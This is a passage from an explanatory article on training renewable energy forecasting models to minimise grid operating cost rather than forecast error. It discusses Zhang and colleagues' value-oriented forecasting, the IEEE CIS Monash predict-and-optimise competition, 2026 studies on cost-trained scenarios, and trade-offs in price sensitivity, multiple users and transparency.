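If θ is a parameter, f the forecast, z the schedule and C the total cost, the gradient in the last step comes from the chain rule:

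dC/dθ = dC/dz × dz/df × df/dθ

Suppose scheduling a slow generator costs 30 per kWh, covering a shortage on the day costs 100 per kWh, and surplus energy earns 10 per kWh. If the wind forecast rises by 1 kWh, the operator schedules 1 kWh less from the generator and saves 30. In an hour with a shortage, the operator must then cover an extra 1 kWh at a cost of 100, so the total cost rises by 70. In an hour with a surplus, the operator earns 10 less, so the total cost falls by 20. A parameter change that raises the forecast by 2 kWh therefore adds 140 to the cost in an hour with a shortage and saves 40 in an hour with a surplus. The program averages these effects over many hours before adjusting the parameter.

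The hardest part to calculate is dz/df, because the schedule solves an optimisation problem and has no simple formula. Software can calculate it from the conditions that an optimal schedule must satisfy. This method fails for decisions to switch a station on or off, because a small change in the forecast usually leaves them unchanged and occasionally reverses one. A common remedy is to let stations be partly on during training.

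Training also accounts for any margin in the simulated decision. If the scheduling program always subtracts 19.3 MW, the model will learn to issue 100 MW, and the farm will still commit 80.7 MW. The double margin appears if the operator starts subtracting only after training.

### A two-level problem

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Value-oriented Renewable Energy Forecasting*, applied this idea to a virtual power plant, a group of generators and flexible resources that one operator runs together. (This is a different group from the one behind *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting*.) They wrote the training as one optimisation problem inside another:

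- Upper level: choose the forecasting model's parameters to minimise the average of D(f) + R(f, a) over all past hours.
- Lower level: D(f) is the lowest day-ahead cost given the forecast f, and R(f, a) is the lowest cost of correcting the error once the outturn a is known.

The lower level represents an operator who first schedules as if the forecast were certain and then deals with the error. The upper level accounts for both costs in setting the forecast.

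Solving the lower level also gives two prices. One is the cost of the last unit of energy scheduled day-ahead, λ, and the other is the cost or value of the last unit used to correct the error, ν. For small changes in the forecast, the loss is

(ν − λ) × e

where e is the forecast minus the outturn. With the prices in the previous example, this is 70e for an over-forecast and 20 × |e| for an under-forecast. Zhang and colleagues' method recalculates both prices after each update to the model, because a different forecast may bring different generators into use.

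*Deriving Loss Function for Value-oriented Renewable Energy Forecasting*, a companion paper, derives the loss for errors of every size. It proves that the loss is piecewise linear if the operating problems are linear, meaning that their costs and limits are straight-line functions of the decisions. As the forecast changes, the best schedule changes in proportion until some generator reaches a limit. Another generator then takes over at a different price, and the slope of the loss changes.

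In the paper's example, the extra cost compared with a perfect forecast is

- 10 × |e| for an under-forecast
- 70 × e for an over-forecast of up to 10 kW
- 170 × e − 1,000 for a larger over-forecast

The second kink is at 10 kW because the cheaper flexible resource runs out there. The cost curve is the same kind as in the dispatch examples, but the researchers derived it from the operator's optimisation problem instead of assuming it or fitting it to simulations.

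### The 2023 results

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a virtual power plant with 40 kW of wind capacity and demand of 50 to 70 kW. They compared it with a forecast trained on squared error and another trained on pinball loss at the 2/9 quantile, which the newsvendor rule gives for prices of 30, 100 and 10.

| Training loss | RMSE (kW) | Day-ahead cost ($) | Correction cost ($) | Total cost ($) |
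|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 7.2 | 33,191 | 6,153 | 39,344 |
| Pinball loss at 2/9 | 9.2 | 37,221 | −1,212 | 36,009 |
| Operating cost | 11.1 | 38,671 | −3,080 | 35,591 |

Training the wind forecasting model on operating cost raised its RMSE by 54% but cut total cost by 9.5%. The model predicted less wind, so the operator scheduled more generation in advance and usually earned money from a surplus on the day.

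The pinball loss achieved 89% of the same saving. An operator who knows the three prices could therefore get most of the benefit from an ordinary quantile forecast, without putting the scheduling program inside the training loop. The full method saved another 1.2%, presumably because it accounted for generator limits that the fixed quantile did not reflect.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their shifted forecast with a stochastic program that used 200 wind scenarios. The average costs were almost the same, $35,846 with the shifted forecast and $35,837 with the stochastic program. In a system this simple, with one uncertain quantity and no network, a single number can apparently capture nearly all the useful information about uncertainty. The shifted forecast took 3.39 seconds to compute for the whole test period and the stochastic program took 419 seconds, but that is only about six seconds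 per day over roughly ten weeks. Speed is a better reason to choose a shifted forecast on a large grid, where a stochastic program might take hours.

### A competition in Melbourne

In a 2021 competition held by the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society, teams could put the safety margin in either the forecast or the decision. *Comparison and Evaluation of Methods for a Predict+Optimize Problem in Renewable Energy* (Bergmeir, de Nijs and colleagues, 2022) describes the results. Teams forecast the demand of six buildings and the output of six solar installations at Monash University for every quarter-hour of November 2020. They then scheduled batteries and classes to minimise the cost of electricity.

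Part of the bill, in dollars, was 0.005 times the square of the month's highest load in kilowatts. If an under-forecast led a team to schedule too much at once and raised the peak from 1,000 to 1,100 kW, the bill rose by $1,050. The same error when load was low would have cost very little.

| Team | Scaled forecast error | Energy cost ($) | Optimised over scenarios? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolghasemi and Esmaeilbeigi | 0.74 | 328,359 | Yes |
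| Bean | 0.65 | 335,107 | No |
| Honda Research Institute | 0.86 | 339,160 | No |
| EVERGi | 0.81 | 340,726 | No |
| SZU-PolyU | 0.77 | 342,810 | No |
| FRESNO | 1.87 | 357,210 | No |
| Stratigakos | 0.85 | 363,168 | Yes |

(The scaled error is the mean absolute error divided by that of a simple seasonal forecast. FRESNO's is too high because the team submitted the wrong solar forecast.)

*State-of-the-art predictive and prescriptive analytics for IEEE CIS 3rd Technical Challenge* (Abolghasemi and Esmaeilbeigi, 2021) explains that the winners minimised the average cost over several scenarios. Their cost was 2% lower than Bean's, although Bean had the most accurate forecast. But the only other team to use scenarios had the highest cost of the seven, so considering uncertainty didn't guarantee a good schedule. The Honda team came third even though its demand forecast was just the median of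 the previous eight weeks. The quality of the optimisation seems to have mattered at least as much as the forecast.

Bean put a safety margin into the decision without using a distribution. According to *How to predict and optimise with asymmetric error metrics*, his program banned battery charging during weekday working hours, in case demand was higher than forecast. He chose this rule from five options by testing them on the previous month.

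The same paper then tested artificial forecasts with the ban in place. In one scheduling problem, forecasts that were 50% too high led to a cost of $36,338, and forecasts that were 50% too low led to $34,204. In the competition entries, by contrast, under-forecasting demand seemed to do more harm. The difference between the two costs may not be real, because some of the computed schedules could have been up to 10% more expensive than the best one. Still, raising the demand forecast to guard against peaks might not reduce costs when the optimiser was already cautious.

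### Evidence from 2026

Newer studies have applied decision-focused training to predictive distributions. The model still produces scenarios, but it learns them from operating costs.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Scenario Generation and Selection for Efficient and Robust Grid Dispatch*, tested training forecasts on cost, using a 14-bus test grid and demand data from southern China. The operator scheduled generation and reserve a day ahead and guarded against some error in the forecast distribution. Training on cost saved between 0.80% and 2.02% with three kinds of generative model that forecast all locations together, but only about 0.1% with a conventional parametric forecast.

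Using scenarios at all made a much bigger difference. Scenarios trained only for accuracy cut costs by 7% to 21% compared with single-number forecasts plus a fixed percentage of reserve. The fixed reserve was a weak baseline, and a reserve based on past errors would probably have narrowed the gap. But the result suggests that an operator should first use an ordinary predictive distribution well, then consider training it on cost.

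In *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (September 2026), Manoharan tries to separate the benefits of cost training from those of better scenarios, using public data from a nine-zone grid in central and western Europe and a four-zone German grid. The operator scheduled each hour independently and made no start-up decisions.

Manoharan trained two versions of the same neural network, one to minimise the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities at once, and the other to minimise the cost of dispatch. Both produced a mean and a standard deviation for each zone, and the operator committed the mean minus one standard deviation. The penalty was 80 for each unit of shortfall and 5 for each unit of surplus.

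| Grid and conditions | Saving from training on cost |
|---|---|
| Germany | 2.82% |
| Central and western Europe | 3.31% |
| Same, 1.5 times the wind and solar output | 4.93% |
| Same, twice the wind and solar output | 5.19% |
| Same, shortfall penalty doubled | 2.76% |
| Same, output and shortfall penalty both doubled | 4.55% |

On the German grid, the cost-trained version had an energy score 18.5% worse than the accuracy-trained one.

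Both versions used a margin of one standard deviation, whatever the prices. The cost-trained model could compensate for an unsuitable margin by changing its mean and standard deviation, but the accuracy-trained model could not. Some of the saving may therefore have come from correcting the margin. The saving was smaller with a higher shortfall penalty, which would make sense if one standard deviation had been too cautious at the original price. A fairer test would let the operator choose the best margin for the accuracy-trained distribution.

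Two other results were close to zero. In one experiment, Manoharan shuffled past forecast errors separately in each zone. This kept each zone's error distribution the same but removed any tendency for zones to be wrong together. Keeping the real pattern saved at most 0.64%, and only when the errors were eight times their historical size. Increasing the number of scenarios from 20 to 200 reduced that saving to 0.21%.

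Zhou and colleagues' results look more favourable to modelling locations together, with costs 2% to 5% lower than with separate models. Manoharan points out that joint training can also change the accuracy of each location's forecast, so it's unclear how much of the saving came from modelling the links between locations. The two studies also used different dispatch problems. Manoharan added ramp limits and a simple reserve requirement in a four-hour version, but the largest saving was still only 0.41%.

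In the other experiment, Manoharan gave the energy score increasing weight alongside cost. The score improved by 12%, while the cost changed by less than 0.1%. Manoharan takes this as evidence that accuracy and operating value are largely separate. But even the most accurate model in this test had trained partly on cost, so the result also suggests that a forecaster can recover some accuracy without giving up the savings. This would help if other people use the same forecast. The test used only one random starting point for training, so it needs repeating.

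### When prices change

A model trained to minimize costs reflects the prices used in training. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of changing those prices afterward. With shortage prices of $90 and $100 per kW, their forecast still resulted in 6% lower costs than a forecast trained on squared error. When they cut the prices to $5 and $15, their forecast resulted in 11% higher costs than the squared-error one. Covering a shortage on the day had become cheaper than scheduling a slow generator in advance, but the model was still forecasting low to avoid shortages.

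Zhang and colleagues suggest including price changes in the training. Otherwise someone has to notice when prices change and retrain the model, which could be difficult in a market like the Nordic one, where the more expensive error can switch between over- and under-forecasting from one quarter-hour to the next. With a predictive distribution, the user only has to calculate a new quantile after a price change.

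### Several users

A forecast shifted to suit one user's costs can be very expensive for a user with different costs. Suppose a second user of the wind forecast pays 10 for each megawatt-hour of over-forecast and 50 for each megawatt-hour of under-forecast. Acting on the first user's 80.7 MW would cost the second user 1,074 an hour, compared with 479 for the mean and 300 for the quantile that matches the second user's costs.

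Users may also differ in which future hours matter most to them. *The Value of Perfect Endpoint Forecasts for Offshore-Wind Thermal Firming* (2026) studied thermal generators that back up an offshore wind farm. When the operator could have a perfect forecast for only one future hour, the next hour was the most valuable, because a decision made now took effect then. For a battery or a slower power station, the most valuable hour could be different. Training a model on one user's costs may therefore improve its accuracy mainly for hours that matter less to another user.

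A supplier could train a separate model for each user, but then a grid operator couldn't simply add up the forecasts for different wind farm owners.

### Computing cost and transparency

Decision-focused training is slow because the program has to solve the scheduling problem repeatedly. Manoharan's cost-trained models took roughly 5 to 40 times as long to train as the accuracy-trained ones. In the companion paper to Zhang and colleagues' study, computing the piecewise linear loss in advance cut training time from 23 minutes to about one minute. Training with squared error took three seconds.

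Most earlier studies used small grids or left out the network. Xu and Teng trained a model on a 118-bus grid with a 24-hour schedule, and cut the time for one pass through the training data from 39 minutes to under 10. That is manageable for a model that needs retraining every few months. Adding scenarios makes training slower, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that a single training example with 200 scenarios would take about seven minutes.

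A shifted forecast is also harder to examine and dispute than a separate margin. An outsider can't tell a deliberate shift from a mistake without the cost function, which may exist only inside the training program. In Australia, energy companies could object to the 95% quantile behind the reserve warnings because the market operator had published it. If the operator had instead trained a model to forecast low reserves, the companies would have had no such number to challenge.
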